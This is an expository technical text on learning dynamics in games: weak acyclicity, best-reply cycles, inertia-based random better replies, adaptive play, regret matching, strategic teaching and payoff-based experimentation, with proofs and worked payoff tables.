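The cycle lasts only because it leaves out player 3. In *Best response adaptation under dominance solvability*, Kukushkin considers games solvable by deleting strictly dominated actions, which always pay less than some other action. He proves that in these games every "non-discriminatory" sequence of individual best replies, one that leaves no player out, reaches an equilibrium in finitely many steps. The same holds when all players switch to best replies at once, the procedure that kept the two drivers blocking each other. If solving the game requires deleting weakly dominated actions, which never pay more than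 some other action but sometimes pay the same, Kukushkin proves only that some path leads from each profile to an equilibrium.

### Games played in turns

In a finite game of perfect information, such as chess, players take turns and see every earlier move. To study better replies in such a game, we treat each player's whole plan as a single action. A plan specifies a move for every position where the player might have to move, including positions that play never reaches.

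In an example from Milchtaich's 2026 paper, player 1 chooses L or R, and player 2 sees the choice and answers with l or r. Plan rl below means that player 2 answers L with r and R with l.

| | Plan ll | Plan lr | Plan rl | Plan rr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L | 3, 2 | 3, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 3 |
| R | 1, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 0 | 2, 1 |

The only pure equilibrium is (R, rr), but the following best replies form a cycle:

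$$(L,rl)\to(R,rl)\to(R,lr)\to(L,lr)\to(L,rl).$$

In the second move, player 2 gains by changing the answer to R from l to r, but also changes the answer to L from r to l. Changing the answer to L doesn't affect player 2's payoff for now, since player 1 has chosen R, but it gives player 1 a reason to go back to L. If player 2 had changed only the answer to R, play would have reached the equilibrium.

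Kukushkin proved in 2002 that every finite game of perfect information is best-reply weakly acyclic. Milchtaich's proof uses a priority rule: a player may adopt a new plan only if it gives a strictly higher payoff than every plan that makes just part of the same change. In the example, this forbids the move from rl to lr, because changing to rr gives player 2 just as high a payoff. A player who can improve always has an improvement that the rule allows. If the rule forbids one, some smaller change gives at least as high a payoff, and the player can keep dropping unnecessary parts until the rule allows the move.

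Suppose that moves under this rule could form a cycle. Among the positions where someone's planned move changes during the cycle, pick one with no such position after it. Say that it belongs to player $i$. Everything after this position stays fixed, so each move available there leads to a fixed outcome. Whenever player $i$ changes the planned move there, the new plan must pay strictly more than a plan that is the same except for keeping the old move at this position. The new move must therefore lead to a better outcome for player $i$ than the old one. Each change at this position improves on the last, so the plan can never return to the original move, and the cycle cannot close. $\square$

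If each player chooses at only one position, no change of strategy has a needless part, so the rule allows every better reply and the game is acyclic. Le Roux and Pauly (2013), in *A semi-potential for finite and infinite sequential games*, restrict better replies in a similar way and prove that play reaches an equilibrium within a quadratic number of steps. They also show that convergence occurs player by player, so a player with cyclic preferences does not stop the others from settling.

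### Equilibria in every smaller game

If we remove plans ll and rr from the last table, only the four profiles of the cycle remain, and the smaller game has no pure equilibrium. A weakly acyclic game can therefore have a subgame (a game made by removing some of the players' actions) with no pure equilibrium.

Fabrikant and colleagues prove that the reverse implication does hold under uniqueness: if every subgame has exactly one pure equilibrium, the game is best-reply weakly acyclic. Their proof is by induction on the size of the game. A game with a single profile is trivial, so suppose that the theorem holds for all proper subgames of a game with equilibrium $e$. For any profile $s$, let $B$ be the set of profiles that best replies can reach from $s$, and consider the subgame made up of all the actions that appear in $B$.

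- If this subgame contains $e$, pick a player who has at least two actions in the whole game. Some profile in $B$ has that player using the action from $e$. Hold that action fixed. The other players now face a smaller game whose only equilibrium is $e$, so a best-reply path leads there.
- If it does not contain $e$, it is a proper subgame with some other equilibrium $e'$, and a best-reply path within it leads from $s$ to $e'$. The subgame includes every best reply available along the way, so this is also a best-reply path in the whole game, and $e'$ belongs to $B$. But $e'$ is not an equilibrium of the whole game, so some player has a best reply that improves on it. The resulting profile is also in $B$, which means that the player's new action is in the subgame. That contradicts the claim that $e'$ is an equilibrium there. $\square$

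The routing game with three networks is an example if we leave out the routes with the lowest possible payoff. Every subgame then has one pure equilibrium, even though the full game has a six-step cycle.

Yamamori and Takahashi (2002), in *The pure Nash equilibrium property and the quasi-acyclic condition*, prove that a two-player game is best-reply weakly acyclic if every subgame has at least one pure equilibrium, even when some subgames have several. This covers finite two-player supermodular games, in which a higher action by one player makes higher actions more attractive to the other.

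With three players, the condition can fail. Yamamori and Takahashi found a counterexample in which each player has three actions, and Fabrikant and colleagues give a slightly simpler one of the same size. Number each player's actions 0, 1 and 2. At (1,1,1), everyone gets 5. The following nine profiles form a cycle:

$$\begin{aligned}&(0,1,0)\to(0,1,2)\to(0,0,2)\to(0,0,1)\to(2,0,1)\\&\to(2,0,0)\to(1,0,0)\to(1,2,0)\to(0,2,0)\to(0,1,0).\end{aligned}$$

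At each of these profiles, the player who moves next gets 4 and the other two get 5. At all other profiles, each player's payoff is the number of their own action, so the payoffs at (2,1,0) are 2, 1 and 0.

No better reply leads out of the cycle, because two players already have the highest payoff in the game and the third can reach 5 only by making the next move of the cycle. The nine profiles therefore form a sink component, so the game is not weakly acyclic, although it has two pure equilibria, (1,1,1) and (2,2,2).

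Yet every subgame has a pure equilibrium. If the subgame contains (1,1,1), that profile is an equilibrium. Otherwise, at least one action is missing, which breaks the cycle because the cycle uses all nine actions. If any of the cycle's profiles remain, following the cycle from one of them leads to a profile where the next move is unavailable. The player who would have made that move has no other way to gain, so that profile is an equilibrium. If none of the cycle's profiles remain, the profile in which each player takes their highest-numbered available action is an equilibrium.

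Fabrikant and colleagues work out exactly when an equilibrium in every subgame is enough:

| Number of players | Actions per player | Does an equilibrium in every subgame suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Any | Yes |
| Three | 2, 2 and any number, or 2, 3 and any number | Only if the game has no payoff ties |
| Three | At least 3 each, or 2 for one player and at least 4 for each of the others | No |
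| Four or more | At least 2 each | No |

"No" here means that a counterexample exists even without payoff ties. In a three-player game with two actions per player and no ties, having exactly one pure equilibrium in the full game is enough for weak acyclicity. This is no longer true when ties are allowed. In another of their examples, a six-step cycle comes within one move of an equilibrium three times, but each time the player who could make that move gets 2 either way and so has no reason to make it.

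### Routing on the Internet

The networks that make up the Internet choose routes with the Border Gateway Protocol. In *Interdomain Routing and Games*, Levin, Schapira and Zohar (2008) treat this as a game in which each network repeatedly picks its best reply, often with only partial information about the others. If the networks' preferences contain no "dispute wheel", the game has a unique pure equilibrium and best replies converge to it. A dispute wheel is a ring of networks, each with its own route to the destination, in which every network would rather send its traffic through the next network in the ring and use that network's route.

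In outline, and assuming no ties, the reason resembles the height argument. Some network must prefer its direct link to the destination over every other route. To find one, we can start at any network and follow its most preferred route to the last network before the destination. If that network prefers another route to its direct link, we follow its most preferred route in the same way. The search either finds a network that most prefers its direct link or returns to one already visited, which would create a dispute wheel. A network that most prefers its direct link will keep it whatever the others do. With that choice fixed, the same search finds a network whose most preferred remaining route passes only through settled networks. Repeating this settles every network.

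The routing game with three networks contains a dispute wheel. Network 1 prefers sending traffic through network 3 to network 2, and then over network 2's direct link, to using its own direct link. Networks 2 and 3 have corresponding preferences for the direct links of networks 3 and 1, respectively. The game is still weakly acyclic, so the absence of a dispute wheel is sufficient but not necessary for weak acyclicity.

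## Why random replies with inertia reach equilibrium

In a weakly acyclic game, every action profile has a path of improvements leading to a pure equilibrium, but the players cannot identify it. If they choose at random among their improvements, they will eventually follow such a path by chance, provided they do not all move at once every time. They must also stop when they reach the equilibrium. A simple rule meets both conditions.

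In each period, every player looks at the last action profile. Players whose action was a best reply repeat it. Each of the others repeats their action with probability λ, the inertia, which lies strictly between 0 and 1, and otherwise switches to a better reply chosen uniformly at random. Players choose simultaneously and independently. They need to know only their own payoff function and everyone's last action, so the rule is uncoupled. It is also stationary, with recall 1.

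Yongacoglu and colleagues build in inertia differently. Their dissatisfied players choose at random among the current action and the better replies, so a player with two better replies keeps the current action with probability 1/3. The proof below also works for that version, with a different constant.

### The proof

Let $|A|$ be the number of action profiles, $n$ the number of players and $k$ the largest number of actions any player has. Suppose the game is weakly acyclic.

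1. At a pure equilibrium, every player's action is a best reply, so everyone repeats it. Once play reaches an equilibrium, it stays there forever.
2. Now take one move on a better-reply path, in which player $i$ switches to a particular better reply. Player $i$ switches with probability $1-\lambda$ and has at most $k-1$ better replies to choose from. Each of the other players stays put with probability 1 or λ. Play therefore makes exactly this move with probability at least
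$$\eta=\frac{\lambda^{n-1}(1-\lambda)}{k-1}.$$
3. From any profile, a shortest path to equilibrium visits no profile twice, so it has fewer than $|A|$ moves. Play follows the whole path without a pause with probability at least $\eta^{|A|}$, and then stays at the equilibrium.
4. Divide time into blocks of $|A|$ periods. Whatever happened earlier, a block that starts away from equilibrium ends at one with probability at least $\eta^{|A|}$. The probability that play is still away from equilibrium after $m$ blocks is therefore at most
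$$\left(1-\eta^{|A|}\right)^m,$$
which goes to 0 as $m$ grows. $\square$

This is almost-sure convergence of play, the strongest of the usual claims. The same proof works when players switch only to best replies, as long as the game is best-reply weakly acyclic. Johnston and colleagues credit that version to Young's 2004 book.

The proof also gives a very loose upper bound on the average time to reach equilibrium. In the 3×3 game whose best replies miss the equilibrium, λ = 1/2 gives η = 1/8. No profile is more than five moves from equilibrium, so we can use blocks of five periods, and the average time is at most $5\times 8^5$, or 163,840 periods. Solving the equations of the Markov chain shows that the true average from the farthest profile, (D,C), is about 35 periods. The bound is much higher because it counts only one route, taken without pauses, while the players can also wait, go round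 the cycle again or reach the equilibrium another way.

### Inertia and random choice

Without inertia, two drivers who start on opposite sides of the road both switch every period and never match. With inertia, they match as soon as exactly one of them switches, which happens with probability $2\lambda(1-\lambda)$ in each period. This probability is 1/2 when λ = 1/2 but only 0.18 when λ = 0.9, because both drivers usually stay on the side they are on. Matching then takes about 5.6 periods on average.

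Larger groups benefit from more inertia. If all $n$ players want to move, the chance that one particular player moves alone is $\lambda^{n-1}(1-\lambda)$, which is largest when $\lambda$ is $(n-1)/n$. For ten players, this chance is about 1 in 1,000 at $\lambda = 1/2$ but about 1 in 26 at $\lambda = 0.9$.

Play may settle without inertia. Marden (2007), in *Learning in Large-Scale Games and Cooperative Control*, describes inertia as "simply a proof device" for a related rule. Simulations suggested that this rule can converge without inertia, though not necessarily in every potential game. The drivers' example shows why one cannot drop inertia altogether, since their game is about as simple as a potential game can be.

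In the 3×3 game, players who start on the cycle and always choose best replies stay on it even with inertia. Only one of them wants to move at any time, so inertia just slows them down. To reach equilibrium, they need to choose at random among their better replies. Suppose that in each period we pick one of the available better-reply moves uniformly at random. At (M,C), the row player moves to U with probability 1/2, and at (U,C) the column player then moves to R with probability 1/2. Each visit to (M,C) therefore leads to equilibrium before the next visit with probability 1/4. The chance that 17 visits in a row fail to do so is $(3/4)^{17}$, or less than 1%.

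When both players may move at once and λ = 1/2, this chance is still exactly 1/4. At (U,C) both want to move. If we ignore periods in which neither moves, three outcomes are equally likely: the column player moves alone and reaches the equilibrium, the row player moves alone and returns to the cycle, or both move and land on (D,R). At (D,R) both want to move again, with the same three kinds of outcome, and this repeats until one player moves alone. Half of the visits to (U,C) therefore end at the equilibrium.

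### Tied best replies

The first step of the proof depends on players repeating any action that is a best reply, even if another action is equally good. Swenson, Eksin and colleagues (2016), in *Distributed Inertial Best-Response Dynamics*, study a rule without this feature, in which players repeat their action with a fixed probability and otherwise play any best reply. Players can then drift away from an equilibrium that is not strict, so the paper assumes that all pure equilibria are strict.

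Suppose again that, in the driving game, driver 2 also gets 1 at (Left, Right). Driver 2 is then indifferent at (Left, Left). Under the rule of Swenson and colleagues, driver 2 eventually switches to Right, driver 1 may then follow, and play settles at (Right, Right), the only strict equilibrium. If players instead keep their current action whenever it is a best reply, both equilibria are absorbing. In this game, the tie affects only which equilibrium the drivers reach. In a game with no strict equilibrium, such as the 2×3 game from Apt and Simon in which tied replies restart the cycle, players who switch between tied replies never settle.

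Swenson and colleagues point out that, for a fixed number of players and actions, the games that violate their assumption have measure zero among all possible games. This is less reassuring for games played in turns, where ties are common because two plans that differ only at positions that play never reaches give the same payoff. For those games, the safer rule is the one that keeps satisfied players on their current plans.

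### When the rule must fail

If only one player, drawn at random, may revise in each period, convergence no longer requires inertia, because nobody else can move, but it still requires weak acyclicity. Apart from the periods in which nothing changes, every run of play is a better-reply path, so if play can reach an equilibrium from every profile, the game is weakly acyclic.

With simultaneous moves, this argument breaks down, because two players may jump out of a sink component together. Imagine a machine with two buttons, each with its own operator, and a supervisor who sets it to Idle, Reset or Run. Each person gets 1 for doing what they want and 0 otherwise. The supervisor wants Idle if neither operator is pressing, Reset if exactly one is, and Run if both are. The operators' wishes depend on the setting:

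| Setting | What each operator wants |
|---|---|
| Idle | To press only if the other operator is not pressing |
| Reset | Not to press |
| Run | To press |

The only equilibrium is Run with both buttons pressed. Suppose the machine is idle, neither operator is pressing, and the players move one at a time. One operator presses, and the other then has no reason to press. The supervisor switches to Reset, the operator lets go, and the supervisor returns to Idle. This cycle can repeat forever, and no better reply leads out of the six profiles involved, so the game is not weakly acyclic.

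If everyone can move at once and λ = 1/2, then from Idle with neither button pressed, both operators press in the same period with probability 1/4. All three people then want to change their actions. With probability 1/8, only the supervisor changes actions, choosing Run, and everyone is satisfied. The simultaneous rule therefore reaches equilibrium with probability 1.

Yongacoglu and colleagues call weakly acyclic games the largest class in which their simultaneous rule is sure to converge. This is consistent with the example, because their definition allows several players to move at once along a path. If the definition allows only one player to move at a time, weak acyclicity is sufficient for the simultaneous rule to converge but not necessary. But allowing simultaneous moves does not help in the game where both players get 9 at the equilibrium but can cycle among four other profiles,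 because only one player wants to move at each profile of the cycle.

### Adaptive play

The players so far have responded only to the last period. In Young's adaptive play, the model from *The Evolution of Conventions*, each player instead sees $k$ plays drawn at random from the last $m$, uses them to predict what the others will do, and chooses a best reply. *Nash equilibrium selection by convention* (Bokrantz, 2010) summarises the details. A convention is a state in which the last $m$ plays were all the same strict equilibrium. Every sample then contains only that equilibrium, so play never leaves it.

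Young's players have no inertia, but they may still repeat an action if they sample the same old plays again. Suppose that every player samples the same $k$ plays for $k$ periods in a row. They may then give the same replies each time, which produces a run of $k$ identical profiles. If this profile is not an equilibrium, the player who moves next on a best-reply path may sample the new run and reply to it, while the others may sample the older plays and repeat their earlier actions. If this continues for another $k$ periods, play has moved one step along the path.

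The memory must be long enough to hold the old samples until play reaches the end of the best-reply path. Young's theorem therefore requires $k\le m/(L+2)$, where $L$ is the maximum, over all profiles, of the length of the shortest best-reply path to a strict equilibrium. Under this condition there are numbers $M$ and $p>0$ such that, from any history, play reaches a convention within $M$ periods with probability at least $p$. By the earlier block argument, play reaches a convention within $rM$ periods with probability at least $1-(1-p)^r$.

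If everyone sees the whole memory, this can fail. Bokrantz gives a game in which two players each choose whether to yield:

| | Yield | Not yield |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 0, 0 | 1, √2 |
| Not yield | √2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose that $k=m$ and that the two players have made the same choice in every remembered period. Each sees the same record of the other, and the game is symmetric, so they keep making the same choice and get nothing in every period. A tie between the two choices could break the pattern, but a tie is impossible because the other player would have to have yielded in a fraction $1/(1+\sqrt2)$ of the remembered periods, and that number is irrational. If each player instead sees only one of the last two periods, and those two periods differ, they look at different ones with probability 1/2, in which case one yields and the other does not.

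Bokrantz also describes what happens if players occasionally make mistakes. No convention is then permanent, but some are harder to upset than others. In the following game, two hunters each choose between a stag, which takes both of them to catch, and a hare:

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| Stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Stag is better if the other hunter chooses it more than two-thirds of the time. With samples of ten, four mistakes are enough to make a stag hunter switch to Hare, but it takes seven to make a hare hunter switch to Stag. As mistakes become rarer, the hunters spend nearly all their time at (Hare, Hare), although each would get twice as much at (Stag, Stag). Without mistakes, either convention can last forever, depending on how play started.

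This result depends on how players sample. Bokrantz reports that in a similar model by Hurkens, players may draw the same past play more than once, so one mistake can fill a whole sample. Play then spends a positive share of the time in each of the two conventions, however rare mistakes become.

### Longer and fading memories

With inertia, the proof extends to many other rules with memory. Swenson and colleagues describe their theorem as an extension of one from Young's 2004 book, in which players remember a fixed number of periods and choose actions that would have given them a higher payoff than their past average. A better reply to past play need not be a better reply to current play. But if inertia makes everyone repeat the current profile until it fills the memory, the two are the same, and the next player to move makes a true better reply. If all $n$ players have inertia λ, they repeat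 a profile for $T$ periods in a row with probability at least $\lambda^{n(T-1)}$. This probability is small but positive, so a path of such pauses and moves also has positive probability.

*Regret Matching with Finite Memory* (Saran and Serrano, 2010) reaches a similar conclusion for players who choose actions they regret not having used in the periods they remember. In games that are weakly acyclic under better replies, every recurrent class of this process consists of a single pure equilibrium played repeatedly.

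The memory can be infinite. Swenson and colleagues require only that, when a profile repeats for long enough, each player's best reply to what they believe becomes a best reply to that profile. In one application, drones divide a set of targets among themselves but can communicate only with nearby drones. Each drone learns of distant drones' choices late, but if no drone changes its choice for long enough, they all learn the current choices. The paper proves that the drones settle at a pure equilibrium with probability 1 and in finite average time, provided that the game is best-reply weakly acyclic and its pure equilibria are strict.

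The drones keep a weighted record of each other's choices. In each period, the old weights are multiplied by $1-\alpha$ and the latest action gets weight $\alpha$. After a drone repeats an action $T$ times in a row, that action has weight at least $1-(1-\alpha)^T$. With $\alpha = 0.1$, this is over 90% after 22 periods, no matter how long the drones have been playing.

The argument fails if players give every past period equal weight. After a thousand periods, they would have to repeat a profile a thousand times before it made up half the record, and the chance of this keeps falling as play goes on. Marden overcomes this problem for potential games without payoff ties, using a rule in which a player who is already best-replying to the record keeps the same action. For that player's next change of action to be a true improvement, the current profile only has to outweigh the periods since the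 player last chose a best reply to the record, however long the record is.

### Rules based on regret

Players can also use the past by tracking regret. A player's regret for an action is the average amount they would have gained by using it in every past period instead of what they did. In Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching, players choose each action with probability proportional to its regret, counting negative regrets as 0. If everyone does this, all positive regrets tend to 0 in every game. But players with no regret can still do badly. Marden gives a three-player game with common payoffs where the two pure equilibria each give everyone 2, but players can also average 0 forever and have no regret.

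Marden, Arslan and Shamma changed the rule in two ways in 2007, and Marden's dissertation contains the full proof. First, regrets fade. Player $i$'s regret for action $x$ follows

$$R_i^x(t+1)=(1-\rho)R_i^x(t)+\rho\big[U_i(x,a_{-i}(t))-U_i(a(t))\big],$$

where ρ is the weight on the latest period. Second, players have inertia. When they do revise, they choose among the actions with positive regret, each with positive probability, and if there are none, they pick any action at random. In every weakly acyclic game without payoff ties, play then converges to a pure equilibrium with probability 1. Best replies are not required on the path, since any action with positive regret has a chance.

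The proof again alternates pauses and moves. If the players repeat a profile long enough, each player's regret for a better reply becomes positive and their regret for a worse reply becomes negative. How long this takes depends on the payoffs. If they lie between 0 and 1, any change of action changes the player's payoff by at least 0.1, and ρ = 0.1, then 30 repetitions are enough for Marden's argument. One player may then make the next move on the path while the others repeat their actions.

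The equilibrium becomes absorbing, meaning that play stays there, only when each player has positive regret for the action they are using. A player with no positive regret for any action chooses at random, even if they are already playing a best reply. Positive regret for the current action can easily arise. Suppose a player leaves a good action by chance and stays away for a while. They come to regret not using it, and eventually return. From then on, their regret for the action is multiplied by $1-\rho$ each period but never reaches 0, so they never again have to choose at random. The proof begins by showing that all players can get into this position, with a probability that has a fixed positive lower bound.

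Marden also simulated 100 drivers choosing among five parallel roads. The numbers on each road fluctuated at first and then stabilised, with nearly equal delays on all five. Each driver tracked only five regrets. Under fictitious play, in which each player replies to the past frequencies of every other player's actions, a driver would have had to track 99 others and average over $5^{99}$ combinations of their choices. The regret rule still requires drivers to know how long the other four roads would have taken. Marden conjectured that similar results hold without inertia and fading memory, but had not found a proof.

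### Strategic teaching

All these theorems assume that everyone follows the rule. Schipper (2015), in *Strategic Teaching and Learning in Games*, asks why a player would want to. Suppose two firms, run by Rowena and Colin, each choose how much to produce. Rowena's profit comes first in each cell:

| | Colin: Low | Colin: Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Rowena: Medium | 16, 12 | 13, 13 |
| Rowena: High | 15, 7 | 9, 6 |

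Medium is always better for Rowena, and Colin's best reply to it is Medium, so the only equilibrium gives each of them 13. But suppose Colin follows the random rule with inertia and Rowena chooses High in every period. Colin's best reply to High is Low, so he will eventually switch to Low and stay there. Rowena then gets 15 a period, and Colin gets 7. Play has settled, but not at an equilibrium, since Rowena could get 16 by switching to Medium. She stays with High because Colin would eventually respond to the switch by choosing Medium too.

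Colin cannot protect himself with a better uncoupled rule. If Rowena's profits from High were 17 and 14 instead of 15 and 9, High would always be better for her, and the only equilibrium would be (High, Low). Colin does not know her profits, so he cannot tell the two games apart, and a rule that finds the equilibrium in the second game must lead him to Low when Rowena acts as if she were playing it. Both are potential games, so restricting the rule to acyclic games does not help. Schipper proves more generally that, averaged over all finite two-player games with a pure equilibrium, a player facing such a learner does strictly better by teaching than by following the rule.

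Common-interest games are an exception. In these games, one outcome is better for both players than every other, and Schipper shows that some uncoupled rule leads to that outcome and gives neither player a reason to deviate from it. The random rule with inertia doesn't guarantee this, since it can settle at a worse equilibrium. For example, if both drivers prefer the left but have settled on the right, one could gain by keeping left until the other follows, though this kind of teaching benefits both.

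In reply to the objection, Schipper argues that economists study learning rules largely because people cannot always work out how to play a game, and such people are unlikely to solve the harder problem of finding the best way to learn. This is only partly convincing, because Schipper also describes an experiment in which people played a similar production game against a computer that always chose its best reply. One participant found a four-period cycle of outputs that earned more than the best fixed output would have. Teaching is less attractive in Young's model because the players come from large populations, so a player who gives up profit today to influence future play may not be the one who benefits.

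The objection is weakest when an engineer designs the players. Marden and colleagues consider systems such as mobile sensors that spread out to cover an area. The designer chooses both the sensors' payoff functions and their learning rule, so the sensors have no separate interests that would lead them to depart from the rule. The harder problem is often that a sensor may lack information about both the other sensors' actions and the payoffs it would have received from different actions.

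## Learning from one's own payoffs alone

Payoff-based players, such as routers that can measure delays only on the routes they use, have to find better replies by experiment. Marden and colleagues prove that such players can reach a pure equilibrium in any weakly acyclic game, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. The players experiment rarely, so when one tries a new action, the others are usually repeating theirs, and the player can fairly compare the new payoff with the old one. Inertia served the same purpose for better-informed players.

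### Safe experimentation

The problem is easiest in identical-interest games, for which Marden and colleagues propose a rule called safe experimentation. Each player has a baseline action, initially the action they played in period 0. In each later period, a player uses the baseline action with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of their actions uniformly at random. The action just played becomes the new baseline only if its payoff is higher than any the player has received before.

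Since all players receive the same payoffs, when one gets a new highest payoff they all do, and their baselines all switch to the profile they have just played. The payoff at the baseline profile therefore never falls, which is why the rule is called safe.

Given any probability $p<1$, if ε is small enough, then in every late enough period the players are at an equilibrium with the highest possible common payoff, with probability at least $p$. The proof is short. Write $|A_i|$ for the number of actions that player $i$ has. In every period, whatever the baselines are, the players land on a best profile with probability at least

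$$\frac{\varepsilon}{|A_1|}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon}{|A_2|}\cdots\frac{\varepsilon}{|A_n|}.$$

This number is positive and does not change over time, so the players find a best profile eventually with probability 1. After that, no payoff can break the record, and the baselines never move again. In each later period everyone plays their baseline action with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which exceeds $p$ if ε is small enough. $\square$

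Suppose two drivers each get 2 if both keep left, 1 if both keep right and 0 otherwise, and each picks an action at random with probability ε = 0.1. Half of these picks are the baseline action, so each driver departs from the baseline in 5% of periods. If both baselines are Right, the drivers try Left together with probability 1/400 in each period. After that, they both keep left in about 90% of periods. Under the random rule with inertia, they could stay on the right forever.

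Outside identical-interest games, a record can trap a player. Here again is the 3×3 game in which best replies can miss the equilibrium, (U,R):

| | Column L | Column C | Column R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row U | 0, 0 | 0.1, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Row M | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row D | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |

If play starts at (M,L), the row player gets 1, the highest payoff in the game. No later payoff can exceed it, so the row player's baseline stays at M forever, even after the column player moves to C and the payoff from M drops to 0. The baselines can therefore never reach (U,R).

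### Simple experimentation

Players can avoid this trap by comparing a new payoff with what their baseline action paid recently instead of with the best they have ever received. In simple experimentation, each player therefore remembers a baseline action and a baseline payoff. They choose actions exactly as before, experimenting at rate ε, and then update what they remember as follows:

| What the player did | New baseline action | New baseline payoff |
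|---|---|---|
| Tried a different action and got more than the baseline payoff | The action just tried | The payoff just received |
| Tried a different action and got the baseline payoff or less | No change | No change |
| Played the baseline action | No change | The payoff just received |

The last case frees the row player to leave M. If the column player's move makes M worthless, the row player's baseline payoff falls to 0 the next time they play M, and other actions can look better again. In *Learning by Trial and Error*, Young calls a choice a passive error when it becomes a mistake because someone else has changed their behaviour.

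To see how an experiment can succeed or mislead, suppose that the baseline profile is (M,C) and that the baseline payoffs are the true ones, 0 and 1. The next three periods might go like this:

| Experiments | Profile played | Payoffs | Baseline actions afterwards | Baseline payoffs afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row player tries U | (U,C) | 0.1, 0 | (U,C) | 0.1, 0 |
| Row player tries M and column player tries L | (M,L) | 1, 0 | (M,C) | 1, 0 |
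| None | (M,C) | 0, 1 | (M,C) | 0, 1 |

The row player's move to U leads out of the cycle, and the column player now needs only to try R. Instead, both players experiment in the same period, the row player with M and the column player with L. The row player gets 1 and adopts M, but that payoff depended on the column player playing L. The column player gained nothing from L and goes back to C. In the next period the row player gets 0 from M, less than the 0.1 from U, and both players are back where they started.

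With ε = 0.01, the chance that the row player alone tries U at (M,C) is about 1 in 300 per period. The chance of the misleading pair of experiments at (U,C) is $(\varepsilon/3)^2$, or 1 in 90,000. Making ε ten times smaller makes the helpful experiment about ten times rarer and the misleading pair a hundred times rarer, and the convergence proof depends on this difference.

### Resistance and rooted trees

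Imagine a process with a bad state and a good state. In each period it leaves the bad state with probability ε and the good state with probability $\varepsilon^2$. Over a long time it must cross equally often in both directions, so the share of time in the good state is

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\varepsilon+\varepsilon^2}=\frac{1}{1+\varepsilon},$$

or about 99% when ε = 0.01. If the probability of leaving the good state were $5\varepsilon^2$, the share would be $1/(1+5\varepsilon)$, which also goes to 1 as ε shrinks. In the limit only the powers of ε matter.

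The resistance of a transition is the power of ε in its probability. Formally, the transition from state $x$ to state $y$ has resistance $r$ if $P(x,y)/\varepsilon^r$ approaches a positive number as ε goes to 0. In simple experimentation, the resistance is the number of players who must deviate from their baseline actions for the transition to happen. The three transitions in the last table have resistances 1, 2 and 0.

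With more than two states, a process can travel between them by many routes, and rooted trees keep track of these. A tree rooted at state $z$ contains one outgoing transition for every other state, chosen so that following the transitions from any state leads to $z$. A formula that *Equilibrium transitions in finite populations of players* credits to Freidlin and Wentzell gives the long-run probability of each state in terms of its trees:

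$$\mu(z)=\frac{\sigma(z)}{\sum_x\sigma(x)},\qquad \sigma(z)=\sum_{T\text{ rooted at }z}\;\prod_{(x,y)\in T}P(x,y).$$

The power of ε in a tree's product is the sum of the tree's resistances, so when ε is small, trees with a low total resistance outweigh all the others. *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (2026) uses the same fact to find which equilibrium a population of cautious players selects.

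A state is stochastically stable if its long-run probability does not go to 0 as ε does. *The Evolution of Conventions* proves that these are exactly the states at the roots of the trees with the lowest total resistance. In the two-state example, the only tree rooted at the good state has total resistance 1 and the only tree rooted at the bad state has total resistance 2, so only the good state is stochastically stable.

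### Why the cheapest trees have equilibria at their roots

In simple experimentation, a state lists every player's baseline action and baseline payoff. A state is current if each baseline payoff is what the player would get at the baseline profile, and stale otherwise. The misleading experiment above led to a stale state, because the row player's baseline payoff was 1 but (M,C) gives that player 0. The proof uses three facts about the cost of moving between states.

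1. A stale state becomes current at no cost. If nobody experiments, all players record what the baseline profile really pays. Leaving a current state always costs at least 1, because without an experiment nothing changes.
2. From a current state that is not an equilibrium, a chain of single experiments leads to an equilibrium, and each costs 1. The game has a better-reply path from the baseline profile, and the players can follow it if the right player tries the right action at each step while the others stay put. The experimenter adopts the better reply and everyone records their true payoff, so the next state is current too.
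3. Moving from an equilibrium to a different baseline profile costs at least 2. A player who experiments alone cannot get more than their equilibrium payoff, so they keep their baseline action. This holds even if the equilibrium is not strict, because a player who does equally well does not switch.

The two experiments in the third fact can happen in the same period or in consecutive periods, and the earlier game of stag and hare shows both cases. Starting from (Hare, Hare), where each hunter gets 2, both may try Stag in the same period, get 4 and adopt it. Starting from (Stag, Stag), hunter 1 may try Hare alone. Hunter 1 gets 3 instead of 4 and goes back to Stag, but hunter 2, having hunted stag alone, records a baseline payoff of 0. If nobody experiments in the next period, hunter 2 records 4 again, and both hunters are back where they started. If hunter 2 tries Hare in that period, it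 pays 3, which is more than 0, so hunter 2 adopts Hare.

Marden and colleagues compare trees on all states, current and stale. Suppose a minimum-resistance tree is rooted at a state $v$ that is not a current equilibrium state.

If $v$ is stale, we can form a tree rooted at the current state $w$ with the same baseline actions by adding the zero-resistance transition from $v$ to $w$ and removing the old tree's transition out of $w$. The removed transition had resistance at least 1, so the new tree has lower total resistance than the old one, which is a contradiction.

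If $v$ is current but its profile is not an equilibrium, we add a shortest chain of single experiments from $v$ to an equilibrium state $e$. A chain of $k$ steps adds $k$ to the tree's cost. We then remove the old tree's transitions out of the $k$ states after $v$ on the chain. The transitions out of the $k-1$ states between $v$ and $e$ each had cost at least 1, and the one out of $e$ had cost at least 2, so this lowers the cost by at least $k+1$. The new tree is rooted at $e$ and has a lower cost than the old one, again a contradiction.

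The second case needs one adjustment if the old tree left $e$ through two successive experiments. The transition out of $e$ then had a resistance of only 1 and led to a stale state, which the tree left by a transition with a resistance of at least 1. Replacing this second transition with the zero-resistance return to $e$ saves at least 1, which makes up the difference.

All the cheapest trees are therefore rooted at equilibria, and the long-run probability that the baseline profile is an equilibrium goes to 1 as ε goes to 0. For play itself to be at that equilibrium, it is enough that nobody experiments, which has probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. This also goes to 1, so the product of the two probabilities exceeds $p$ once ε is small enough. $\square$

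In some games, players cannot reach every state from every other state by experimenting. If all payoffs are equal, for example, nobody ever changes their baseline action. In such games, the tree argument applies separately within each recurrent class. Each class contains an equilibrium because a chain of single experiments leads from any state to an equilibrium.

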